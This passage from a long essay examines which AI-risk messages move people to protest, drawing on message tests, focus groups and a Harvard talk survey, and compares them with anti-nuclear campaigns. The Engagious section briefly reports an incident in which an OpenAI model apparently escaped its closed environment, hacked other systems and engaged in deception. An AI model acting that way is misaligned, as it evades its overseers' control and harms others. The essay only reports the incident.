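Ward and her colleagues measured concern, which is closer to fear than to anger and doesn't necessarily lead people to protest. In a climate change experiment, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,654 American parents to read a factual climate report or one of two AI-written letters, either from an unspecified person in the future or from someone claiming to be their own future child. The second letter seems about as direct a way as possible to make someone who doesn't exist yet feel real to the reader. Both letters increased empathic concern for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or donations to an environmental charity.

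The letters include a victim but do not necessarily identify a wrong. A parent can feel sorry for the child in the letter without being angry with anyone or knowing what to do. Gamson's theory would explain the result this way, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

*The As-If Machine* (2026) found a similar gap with a different method. Participants worked with an AI system to write a personalized scene from a future in which they lived with a long-term risk. In two studies, each on a different risk, this made the danger feel close, but it changed their attitudes less reliably, including what they wanted done about the risk.

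### What people think is bad about extinction

Some campaigners appeal to the huge number of people who might live in the future. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber examined how much weight ordinary people give to these possible future people. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They asked participants whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

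Parfit thought extinction was far worse than near-extinction because it would also end humanity's future. Most participants disagreed. They thought people should prevent extinction, but fewer than a quarter of those who read the basic version judged losing the last 20 per cent of people to be worse than losing the first 80 per cent. If only deaths count, the majority were right, because more people die in the first loss.

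Schubert and his colleagues then varied the question to find out why. More people judged extinction to be uniquely bad when the species was zebras, when the catastrophe sterilized people without killing them, or when the researchers told them to consider the long-term consequences. Most people judged it uniquely bad when told that survivors would have a far better future. The researchers concluded that people normally focus on the immediate death and suffering, so in the basic version they think little about the lost future.

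So people do give some weight to those who would never be born, but only when prompted. This suggests that campaigners who want to provoke anger should talk about the people who would be killed, and that arguments about trillions of future lives will add little for most listeners. It also fits dyadic morality, since someone who is never born is very far from being a suffering patient.

### Do reminders of death make people turn away?

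Another objection to this advice is that extinction messages fail because people defend themselves against thoughts of their own death. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They work for organizations including the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that people control their anxiety about death by clinging to their self-esteem and their culture's view of the world. On this account, a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would catch people's attention, but most of them would then dismiss it.

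For a long time the evidence for the theory looked excellent. A 2010 meta-analysis by Burke, Martens and Faucher covered 277 experiments and found an average correlation of .35, which is large for this kind of research. In the typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others write about something else, such as watching television. Then they all read one essay that praises their country and one that criticizes it. If the theory is right, those who wrote about death will show a stronger preference for the author who praises the country.

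*Many Labs 4*, published in 2022, tried to repeat one of the classic experiments. It found no such effect in data from 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants, whether or not the laboratories had followed advice from the original researchers. Some defenders of the theory replied that several laboratories had tested fewer people than the project's plan required, and that the effect reappeared in part of the data when they excluded those laboratories. Their reply has not restored the original confidence in the effect. Given the size of the literature and how clearly this replication failed, selective publication probably accounts for a good deal of the average of .35.

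Even a successful replication would show only that people prefer a patriotic essay after thinking about death. Trippenbach and colleagues need evidence that people reject warnings about death. Someone could prefer the essay and still take a warning seriously, perhaps more seriously if the danger threatened the country they had just been defending.

More direct evidence comes from a public talk and two-sided conversation about AI extinction risk at Harvard, where researchers surveyed the audience before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the risk from advanced AI, if its development went on unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Views shifted most among people who knew least about the subject, and 96 per cent of those who answered afterwards agreed that the risk should be a global priority. Hearing about human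 extinction for an evening did not lead the audience to dismiss the risk. But these people had chosen to attend, and their estimates were already high. Anyone who can't bear the topic would have stayed at home. There was also no comparison group.

The general public doesn't look much like an audience in denial either. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 per cent of people say that loss of control over AI concerns them, a figure that has held steady. They also show that AI ranks low among the problems people consider important, and that few people search online for "AI extinction". In their own tests of messages about AI, existential risk came last. These findings could mean that people are pushing away thoughts of death, but they could equally mean that people find the risk worrying and have more pressing things to worry about.

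They also acknowledge a case that is awkward for their argument, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which showed mass death in a nuclear war and, by their account, influenced both public opinion and policy. They say it succeeded because viewers could relate nuclear war to Hiroshima and to the bombed cities of the Second World War, which millions still remembered, whereas nobody has experienced an AI takeover. That may well be right, but it would mean the obstacle to the AI message is that people can't picture the deaths it warns of, which is nearly the opposite of finding them too frightening to think about.

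## Which AI messages move people in the tests so far?

One organization in the United States and one in Britain have tested warnings of extinction against warnings about other AI harms, and extinction came last in both tests. This doesn't show that extinction warnings have no effect, because the American test could only rank messages against one another, and the figures in circulation from the British test don't show how large the effects were. In two less rigorous studies, a series of focus groups and a survey at a public talk, people took the danger more seriously after hearing a real example or an hour of argument.

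### Eighteen messages, ranked

Trippenbach and colleagues ran the American test on 20 and 21 October 2025, with 1,063 people from online survey panels. They wanted to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of fifteen rounds, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

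Survey researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. It prevents people from rating everything highly, as they tend to do on ordinary scales.

Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst of the four shown, and existential risk scored lowest. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

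The arithmetic shows how little a low score means by itself. The respondents answered 1,063 × 15 = 15,945 questions. With four messages in each, that makes 63,780 appearances, or about 3,540 for each of the 18 messages. The simplest score is

(best picks − worst picks) ÷ appearances

A message with 1,200 best picks and 600 worst picks would score (1,200 − 600) ÷ 3,540, or about +0.17, while one with 500 best picks and 1,300 worst picks would score about −0.23. Trippenbach and colleagues seem to have used this kind of score, since they say two mental health messages averaged zero because people picked them as best and worst almost equally often.

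Each question produces one best pick and one worst pick, so the 18 messages together have 15,945 of each, and the differences between best and worst picks cancel out. Because the messages appear about equally often, their scores sum to zero, and so do the averages for the six themes. Weighting the respondents to resemble the population doesn't change this, since each person makes fifteen picks of each kind. Unless all the themes tie, at least one must score below zero, however good the messages are.

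A MaxDiff test ranks messages against each other but has no comparison group that reads no message, so it can't show whether any of them works. Suppose 5 per cent of people would contact a representative without reading anything, 12 per cent after reading about jobs, and 9 per cent after reading about extinction. Extinction would still get a negative score if the other themes did better, and a campaigner who saw only the ranking might drop a message that nearly doubled the response. One of the 18 messages would also rank first even if none of them had any effect.

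Subtracting worst picks from best picks also hides disagreement. A message with 1,000 best picks and 1,500 worst picks scores −0.14, while a blander one with 600 and 500 scores +0.03. The bland message might suit a candidate who needs a majority, but a protest movement, which needs only a small share of the public to care a great deal, might do better with the divisive one. Mortal danger came last among the themes Trippenbach and colleagues tested, but they admit that early warnings of it moved people like themselves to act. They think members of the AI safety community are unusual in this respect, which is probably right.

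Three messages are also a very small sample of a theme. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it pulled its theme below zero. Three different messages about extinction might have done better or worse. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a small number of the vast range of possible messages.

### Were the winners present harms?

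Trippenbach and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that concrete, immediate harms mobilize people and distant ones do not. American unemployment was 4.2 per cent when they wrote, so most people who worried about losing their job to AI were worrying about the future. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe with weapons of mass destruction either, but that theme did better than inequality and mental health, where people can already point to cases. Whether listeners can picture the harm happening to them or their families seems to matter more than whether it is already happening. The weapons theme may also have done well because somebody has to use the weapons.

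They also suggest that extinction messages failed because people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and more than 500-fold in three years, and few people would guess the second number from the first. Someone who underestimates this growth may find a scenario of rapidly self-improving AI absurd. This explanation is plausible, but their test didn't examine it, and they say they have no direct experimental evidence that any of their proposed mechanisms operates with AI messages.

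The success of the jobs theme is less encouraging for a protest movement than it looks, because people in focus groups cared deeply about work but rarely connected a threat to their own job with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. They were worried but didn't think anyone had wronged them, and they resemble the unemployed television viewers who did not respond to unemployment as a shared cause. Participants responded differently to the subject of children, and kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides the press had linked to chatbots. The three messages about children also varied less in their scores than the messages on any other theme.

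Google searches fit this pattern. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statement on extinction risk, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, and through the international summit at Bletchley Park later that year. They rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported Raine's death. People made these searches without a researcher prompting them, though searching takes much less commitment than protesting.

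### Eleven arguments and a petition

Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, ran a randomized trial to find out which AI harms move people from concern to action. The trial, which the Lab describes in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, tested 11 arguments on 3,467 people. The topics included the environment, job losses, algorithmic bias, surveillance and extinction by a superintelligent AI. Environmental harm was the most closely tied to willingness to act. Job losses, the harm people mention most often without prompting, ranked much lower, and extinction ranked last.

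According to a second-hand summary on an online forum, the trial was preregistered, took place in March 2026 and sampled British adults. The summary reports that environmental harms scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. It also reports that more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. The ranking agrees with the Lab's own account, but the exact values need more caution because they are second-hand.

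The Lab planned from the start to record both what people said they would do and concrete steps they took, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group, according to its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where projects look for donors. Recording these steps makes the trial more useful than a ranking of sentences. But the total number of signatures can't show which argument persuaded the signers, or how many would have signed without reading any of them. Finding that out requires comparing signatures between groups who read different arguments, and with a group who read nothing about AI.

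Even with 3,467 participants, such a comparison would be fairly imprecise. If the Lab divided people equally and each read one argument, there were about 315 in each group. If around a quarter of people sign, the margin of error on the difference between two such groups is about 7 percentage points. It would be easy to distinguish a very good argument from a very bad one in a trial like this, but it would be hard to distinguish arguments ranked next to each other.

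### What an index of 14 hides

An index that gives the top argument a score of 100 preserves the order and the relative gaps but removes the size of the effects. Suppose that zero on the index means no more willingness to act than among people who read nothing. The same three scores could then come from either of these invented sets of results:

| Argument | Index | Extra people willing to act, if effects are large | Extra people willing to act, if effects are small |
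|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 100 | 20 in 100 | 2 in 100 |
| Jobs | 58 | 11.6 in 100 | 1.2 in 100 |
| Extinction | 14 | 2.8 in 100 | 0.3 in 100 |

If the effects are large, a campaigner who uses the extinction argument instead of the environmental one wins about 17 fewer supporters for every hundred people reached. If the effects are small, the difference is fewer than two supporters per hundred, and a trial of this size would be too small to distinguish the arguments' effects.

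How to read these scores also depends on what zero means. Researchers often rescale results so that the worst option scores 0 and the best 100, but extinction came last with 14, so the Lab must have done something else. If zero is the score of people who read nothing, the extinction argument helped a little. If zero means that nobody was willing to act, people who read nothing might have scored above 14, and the argument might have put people off. A campaigner would want to know which is true before giving up on the message.

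### Warfare or water?

Another summary of the Lab's work seems to contradict this ranking. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that Social Change Lab found that AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern, and concludes that warfare is therefore the issue most likely to lead to protest.

The two accounts may describe answers to different questions. People could worry most about autonomous weapons and still be most willing to act over a data centre. If so, the Network's mistake is the inference it introduces with "therefore", because the Lab warns in its article that job loss, the harm people mention most, isn't the one that best moves them to act. The Network may also have had a separate poll by the Lab in mind. Its update leaves the disagreement unresolved, but it reports a result about concern, which doesn't overturn a ranking of willingness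 to act.

Some independent evidence supports the strength of environmental arguments. In an online experiment, Brodeur found that negative messages about AI's effect on the environment raised support for regulation and reduced support for government subsidies. It made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message.

It is harder to say why the environment did so well. The Lab points out that a data centre is tangible and needs a planning application, a zoning decision and a water permit, and that elected officials have to approve or reject it. The Lab cites a Gallup survey in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53 per cent for a nuclear power plant. In the terms of framing theory, a campaign against a data centre has a named company to oppose, a prognosis (refuse the permit) and a realistic chance of success. The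 extinction argument differs in all these ways as well as in timing, and the trial can't show which difference was responsible because the Lab compared whole arguments. An extinction argument that named a company and asked for a particular vote might have scored better than 14.

### What anger predicted

The Lab's trial also found that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. This is the result that matters most for injustice framing. The forum summary calls anger the only emotion that predicted action, a stronger claim than the Lab makes in its article. Both versions are consistent with Gamson's account and with the pooled studies, in which anger was more closely related to protest than a less emotional judgment of unfairness was.

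But the Lab randomly assigned people to arguments, not to being angry. Suppose two people read the same page about data centres. One already distrusts technology companies, and she becomes angry and signs the petition. The other has no strong opinion and does neither. Anger predicts signing in this pair, but the first reader might have signed anyway because of her distrust. Although randomization spreads such people evenly across the arguments, the angry and calm readers of the same argument may still differ.

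A better test would keep the harm constant and vary the blame. Everyone would read the same account of extinction risk, but half would also read that a specific company had ignored its own staff's warnings. If that half became angrier and signed more often, that would be some evidence that the injustice frame works. But the added sentences might have worked by making the danger more believable, so researchers would have to check for that too.

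There is also evidence that anger in a message is different from anger in its readers. Stefan Leach of Lancaster University and his colleagues analysed 1.2 million posts on X that linked to nearly 25,000 petitions on Change.org. Neuroscience News reports that posts expressing moral outrage got more likes and reposts, but outrage was not associated with more signatures. Posts that appealed to helping others or to a group identity were associated with more signatures, though they spread less. The study was observational, so the petitions that attracted outrage may have differed in other ways. Still, the results suggest that how widely an angry message spreads may be a poor guide to whether people will act on it.

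### From jobs to a machine that broke out

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tried to combine present and future harms into a single story. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, held on two days in July and two in August. In a dial test, participants listen to a script, turn a dial up or down to show how much they like each part, and then discuss it.

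The story that did best began with current problems, including jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then moved to an emerging problem, and on to catastrophes caused by people misusing AI or by AI itself. It ended with specific regulations, such as government testing and requiring companies to report worrying incidents.

In July, the middle of the script supported its warning of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies and have said that the technology could be dangerous. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had never heard of the incident. Many were horrified and no longer saw the warnings about future dangers as scaremongering.

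This fits the idea that a frame needs evidence people can point to. The incident physically injured nobody, but it gave the warning some of the evidence it had lacked, because it had already happened and involved a named company and a system that did something its makers had not authorized. The new script also admitted that the danger sounded like a Hollywood film, and participants responded by naming films such as *The Terminator* and *2001*. In this setting, at least, the resemblance did not stop people from taking the risk seriously.

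Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script between rounds, so we can't be certain that Hugging Face accounts for all of the improvement. For instance, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users did not believe of themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. The firm expected from the start that present harms should come first. The script did well in that order, but the firm reports no test of one that opened with catastrophe, so the advantage of that order remains an assumption.

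Focus groups can show that a line fails and why, but they are a poor way to measure how many people a message would move, because the groups are small and participants influence one another as they talk. The summary leaves out the client's name, the number of participants and all dial scores. Engagious also tested an optimistic pro-AI script and found its arguments weak, but readers can't tell whether that script was the best case the industry could make.

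In the first round of focus groups, participants supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives were wary of "more regulation" in general but warmer towards particular measures. If these results hold outside the focus groups, campaigners may be able to win approval for rules that reduce the chance of AI killing everyone without convincing people that it could happen. But the catastrophe frame would have to produce protest, which is harder to get than approval.

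### An hour at Harvard

The messages in the MaxDiff test were about a sentence long, which may put messages about extinction at a disadvantage. Nearly everyone can see how someone might lose a job and why that would be bad, but the claim that AI could kill everyone raises questions that can't be answered in a sentence.

Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke to an audience at Harvard for about 13 minutes on 11 March 2026. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Soares and Kestin reported the results themselves in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

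The 20-point rise in the median estimate of the risk overstates the effect. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 and 60–80 per cent, so the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The mean rose by about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 chose the same range again, 29 went up and 6 went down.

Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The first result is the most useful for campaigners, because a movement has to recruit newcomers, but 15 people at a Harvard book talk are a weak basis for predicting how the public would respond.

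About 180 people attended, and 40 of them answered the first survey but not the second. If those who disliked the talk were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the measured shift is too large. Some attendees may also have given the answer they thought was expected, although the poll was anonymous. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent of respondents already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same wording.

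The survey didn't measure anger or intention to act. It shows that a long argument can change what some people believe about the risk, which the short tests didn't examine, but not whether any of them would join a protest.

### Preference, concern, intention, signature

| Study | Participants | What it measured | How extinction did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Preference among messages | Last of six themes |
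| Social Change Lab | 3,467 British adults | Willingness to act, and a petition | Last of 11 arguments |
| Engagious | Conservative and liberal focus groups | Reactions to a script, and discussion | More believable after a real example |
| Harvard talk | 89 members of an audience | Estimated risk, confidence and priority | Mean estimate rose 6 points |

Preferring a message is easy to confuse with being moved by it. Someone can prefer the message about jobs to the one about extinction and be moved by neither. Every story in Tabi Ward's experiment raised concern, so a test of concern can make nearly any message look like a success. A MaxDiff test ranks messages against each other, so some will look like failures even if they all raise concern. Many of the apparent conflicts between studies of AI messages probably arise because the studies measure different outcomes.

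The petition is the only measure in the table of something people did. Signing at the end of a paid survey takes a few seconds and comes just after the researcher has directed the person's attention to AI, but a signature is still better evidence than a statement of intent. None of the four studies included a follow-up a month later to see who had written to a politician or gone to a meeting.

The two rankings also covered different themes. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test an environmental theme, so jobs ranked first without being compared with the theme that won in Britain. The British trial tested damage to relationships but, according to the forum summary, did not test the danger that AI companions pose to children, which is close to a theme that did well in America. The results therefore can't be combined into one ranking. Both tests did compare jobs with extinction, and jobs did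 better in both countries, by both methods. That is the firmest finding in this group of studies, though it applies to short messages given to people who had not sought them out.

### Is worry about losing control falling?

Message tests are easier to interpret when we know what the public thought beforehand, but the figures on prior opinion conflict. Trippenbach and colleagues' steady figure of around 60 per cent draws partly on a survey by Trippenbach's own organization, the Seismic Foundation. According to the forum summary, the same foundation found that worry about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years.

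The two can't both be true of the same question asked of the same population. Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, so its survey can't by itself show a change over two years. The 67 per cent figure must come from an earlier survey, perhaps one with different wording or in different countries. Changes in wording could easily produce a gap like this. If a poll lets people say they are "somewhat" or "very" concerned, counting both answers might give 60 per cent, while counting only "very" might give 30.

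Other polls don't suggest that the public has relaxed about AI in general. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that the share of British adults who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48 per cent in October 2023 to 52 per cent in June 2026, while the share who see more benefits fell from 38 to 34 per cent. The change is small, and the question isn't about loss of control. People who limit their use of AI most often gave privacy and data security as the reason, and people can become warier of chatbots while dismissing the idea that machines will take over. Still, it would be surprising if worry about control nearly halved while the public's overall view of AI got slightly worse.

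The claim of a collapse therefore looks doubtful, and the claim of stability needs better evidence than polls that asked different questions. A pollster could settle the matter by asking similar samples the same question every year. Whatever the answer, campaigners have difficulty turning worry into protest. Even if only 36 per cent of adults are worried, that is many more people than have ever protested about AI.

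## How did anti-nuclear movements frame a war that had not happened?

Campaigners against nuclear weapons also had to turn worry into protest over a war that has still not happened. The campaign against fallout in the 1950s and early 1960s pointed to living victims, the children of ordinary American families. The Nuclear Freeze campaign of the 1980s drew enormous crowds largely without pointing to victims. The campaign behind the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons turned to people injured by nuclear explosions decades earlier.

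### Strontium-90 and baby teeth

Every nuclear explosion produces strontium-90, a radioactive material that resembles calcium and goes wherever calcium goes. The Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet for the public, described how it reached children. Explosions pushed strontium into the stratosphere, rain and snow brought it down, plants took it up from the soil, and cows passed it into their milk. Children drank the milk while their teeth and bones were forming.

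People in St. Louis, Missouri, had particular reason to worry, because a 1956 Public Health Service report suggested that the area was a radioactive "hot spot". In 1958 local scientists and other residents founded the Committee for Nuclear Information. That December it began asking families for their children's baby teeth so that a laboratory could measure the strontium in them. Louise Reiss, a physician, ran the survey with scores of women volunteers. Schools and libraries gave out forms, children's television programmes promoted the survey, and each donor received a button that read "I Gave My Tooth to Science". The Missouri Encyclopedia says more than 300,000 teeth were eventually collected.

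The survey gave a distant danger a victim any parent could picture. It also gave families something to do and drew attention to explosions that particular governments, including their own, had chosen to set off.

But strontium in a tooth showed only that a child had been exposed to fallout. Most of these children would never become ill from it, and nobody could tell which of them would. In the earlier comparison, fallout was like the poison, because it gave each of millions of children a small, separate risk, and nuclear war was like the dam. The campaign made parents angry about fallout, and many of its leaders hoped that this would also turn people against nuclear war.

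The Committee presented itself as a source of information, while other groups did most of the blaming and demanding. In 1962 SANE, a disarmament group, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement that showed the paediatrician Benjamin Spock looking down at a small girl, under the words "Dr. Spock is worried". On 1 November 1961 women in about sixty American cities left their homes and jobs for a day to protest against nuclear testing. Women Strike for Peace, which grew out of that protest, spoke for mothers, a much more definite "we" than humankind. Heaney credits these two groups in particular with bringing arms control into electoral politics. Their most immediate demand was that governments stop the tests, which a government could do simply by deciding to.

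This division of labour probably helped. During the Cold War, a parent who suspected peace campaigners of communist sympathies could still trust a dentist.

### Did the teeth bring about the treaty?

On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. According to the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*, the tooth findings reached President Kennedy and the Senate and led to the signing. Alvarez and Mangano (2022) make the weaker claim that the results played an important role in the treaty's ratification.

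The dates make the stronger claim doubtful. The survey's best-known result, repeated in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*, is that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. But children start to lose their baby teeth at about six, so the survey could hardly have measured the 1963 children before 1969. The Week's obituary, *Louise Reiss, 1920–2011*, says her husband presented this finding to a Senate committee two months before the signing. He did testify for the treaty, but he must have used earlier results.

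Activism may have contributed to President Eisenhower's temporary halt to hydrogen bomb tests, but the survey can't have. The American moratorium began at the end of October 1958, weeks before the survey started, and the laboratory was not working until 1961. The Missouri Encyclopedia dates the halt to 1959 and suggests that both probably contributed.

Kennedy had other reasons to want a treaty. Even PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage*, which celebrates the survey, says he was already seeking one. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both superpowers, and both wanted to make it harder for other countries to build the bomb. Negotiators had a separate reason to leave out underground tests, because they could not agree on how many inspections it would take to catch cheating. Leaving them out also makes the treaty look like a response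 to the fallout campaign, since the tests it banned were the ones that spread the most fallout. But Eisenhower had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone in April 1959, before the laboratory had measured any teeth.

Kennedy clearly thought that the danger to children would help him win support. In a televised address on 26 July 1963, he granted that the number of children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones and leukaemia in their blood might seem small beside natural hazards, but said that this was "not a statistical issue". He said that the loss of even one life mattered, and so did the malformation of one baby, who might be born long after his listeners were gone. He was asking the country to care about statistical victims, some of whom did not yet exist. Several years of public argument about milk and teeth had probably made this appeal easier.

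The campaign therefore seems to have made an atmospheric test ban more popular and easier to ratify, which would be a large achievement. It is much less clear that the treaty depended on the campaign. *Disarmament Movements in the United States* calls the movement against atmospheric testing the most effective of the American peace movements.

### Cleaner milk, more bombs

The treaty did not reduce the number of tests. By the usual counts, the United States carried out about 350 nuclear tests up to the end of 1963 and about 700 afterwards. The Soviet Union carried out about 220 and then nearly 500 more. Because both tested only underground after the treaty, far less strontium reached children's milk. France and China did not sign, and they kept testing above ground until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

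The arms race also continued after the treaty, and the world's stock of nuclear weapons roughly doubled to about 70,000 by the mid-1980s. Alvarez and Mangano, who admire the survey, conclude that the treaty did not slow the build-up.

*Disarmament Movements in the United States* describes the movement as facing a predicament after the treaty was ratified. The children had been victims of the tests, not of a nuclear war, so governments could protect them without making war any less likely. Once the tests moved underground, the movement lost the evidence that had made the wider danger seem close. The St. Louis committee renamed itself the Committee for Environmental Information and turned to other kinds of pollution.

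### The Freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her proposal became the Nuclear Freeze campaign. Everyone was a potential victim of a nuclear war. The campaign asked both governments to stop together, so it did not need to blame only one of them.

Gamson would call this an aggregate frame and expect it to do badly. Yet on 12 June 1982 around three quarters of a million people marched to Central Park in New York. According to a history published by Macmillan, it was the largest protest rally in the United States up to that time. The march is probably the best evidence from the nuclear case that a movement can grow very large without a present victim.

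The demand probably explains much of the Freeze's appeal. It fit in one sentence and applied equally to Americans and Soviets, and people could support it without agreeing on who had caused the danger. But the marchers did have people to be angry with. The Reagan administration was building up its nuclear forces, and a Pentagon official, T. K. Jones, had told a reporter that most Americans could survive a nuclear war by digging a hole, covering it with doors and piling dirt on top. As with nuclear power a few years earlier, officials' actions and statements at the time may have given campaigners someone to blame when the disaster itself had not happened.

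The activists disagreed about whom to blame. Robert Benford studied the disarmament movement in Austin, Texas, and published two papers on it in 1993. Benford and Snow report that the groups he studied fought bitterly over the main cause of the nuclear threat. Some blamed general moral decline, while others blamed runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism or an outdated system of rival states. They also disagreed about whether the United States, the Soviet Union or both were at fault.

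Benford called arguments over the problem and its solution "frame disputes". Activists also argued about how to present their case to recruit the most people. In one dispute, a peace coalition tried to stop the local Revolutionary Communist Party from displaying images of guns, clenched fists and burning American flags at an event, because the organizers thought the images contradicted their nonviolent message. Benford concluded that such disputes both harmed and helped the movement.

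At least once, the claim that everyone was a victim failed badly. *Dramaturgy and Social Movements* (Benford and Hunt, 1992) describes a barbecue that the Austin Peace and Justice Coalition held in a poor neighbourhood to recruit people from minorities. An activist told a middle-aged black man about a march against new missiles in Europe. He replied that a nuclear war was about the best thing that could happen, because "we'd finally be on an equal footing with white folks". This is one remark, recalled by the activist, and the man may have been joking. But it shows why a danger that threatens everyone equally may not unite people whose lives are already very unequal.

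### Urgency and hopelessness

In his other 1993 paper, Benford found that stressing severity and urgency weakened activists' belief that they could succeed, and that they fell back on duty. Suppose an activist says that nuclear war is likely within five years. To expect success, her listeners must believe that a petition could change public opinion, elect different leaders and produce a treaty that both sides carry out in that time. If she gives them fifty years, success becomes more plausible, but they have less reason to spend this Saturday campaigning. Someone who thinks it shameful to stay silent can march without expecting to win, so a sense of duty may keep committed activists going. Appealing to duty seems a weaker way to recruit people who don't yet feel it, though Benford's finding doesn't tell us whether it is.

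Benford collected his material through interviews, documents and what he and Hunt describe as overt participant observation, which means taking part in a movement whose members know they are being studied. They used grounded theory, building their categories from what they found instead of starting with a hypothesis to test. This method is good for discovering a tension that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire, but it is weaker for establishing causes. For example, activists who already doubted they could win may have talked more about the severity of the threat. Benford also had no comparison group of activists who played the danger down.

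The finding also concerns the people who gave the warnings, and their audiences may have reacted differently. The warnings may have affected activists' confidence, but they did not stop hundreds of thousands of people from marching in 1982.

Benford and Hunt also describe an event that seems to have restored some of the missing confidence. In 1985 about 175 people gathered at a peace camp named after Pantex, the Texas plant where the United States assembles its nuclear weapons. Two survivors of the atomic bombings described the day they were bombed, their struggle to live and how others shunned them afterwards. Then an American said he had flown over Hiroshima after the bombing to film the damage. He broke down, embraced the survivors and cried out at what "we" had done to them. The host called it an extraordinary reconciliation, and the audience stood and applauded.

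Benford and Hunt interpret the scene as encouraging the audience by showing that even an opponent could change sides. Their evidence is field notes on people who already cared enough to come to a peace camp. The notes record pity, tears and then joy, but no anger. The man closest to being a culprit was on the stage, and the survivors' suffering became an occasion for forgiving him. Real victims make it easier to build an injustice frame, but campaigners can also use their testimony for very different purposes.

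### A treaty built on testimony

The humanitarian campaign used survivors' testimony to support a legal demand. Governments had usually discussed nuclear weapons in terms of strategy, mainly asking whether one side's weapons deterred the other side. The campaigners asked what a nuclear explosion does to people's bodies, and whether any hospital or relief agency could cope with the aftermath. Governments and campaigners examined these questions at conferences in Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki spoke, as did people from places where governments had tested nuclear weapons.

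On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, while the Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The treaty bans the possession of nuclear weapons as well as their use. Its preamble acknowledges the suffering of the *hibakusha* (survivors of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki) and of people affected by nuclear tests. The treaty also obliges member states to help victims under their jurisdiction.

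This campaign could point to real victims and made a precise demand. It treated the weapons themselves as the evil, but the states that kept them, or relied on an ally's, became the obvious culprits. It pursued a treaty banning the weapons without waiting for the nuclear-armed states to agree, hoping that a ban would stigmatize the weapons and gradually put pressure on those states.

All nine nuclear-armed states stayed out of the negotiations, and none has joined the treaty. The governments that voted for it had no nuclear weapons to give up, which made it much easier for them to agree. The testimony may have moved their diplomats, but many of these governments had wanted disarmament for decades, so its effect is hard to judge.

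The treaty also did not come from a mass protest movement like the Freeze. Heaney describes the American anti-nuclear movement as mostly in abeyance since the end of the Cold War, and Meyer writes in *How to Save the World* that it is "astonishingly easy" to forget the roughly 12,000 nuclear weapons that remain. The humanitarian campaign is therefore better evidence about how to persuade governments than about how to draw large crowds to protest.

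### Does Hiroshima spoil the comparison?

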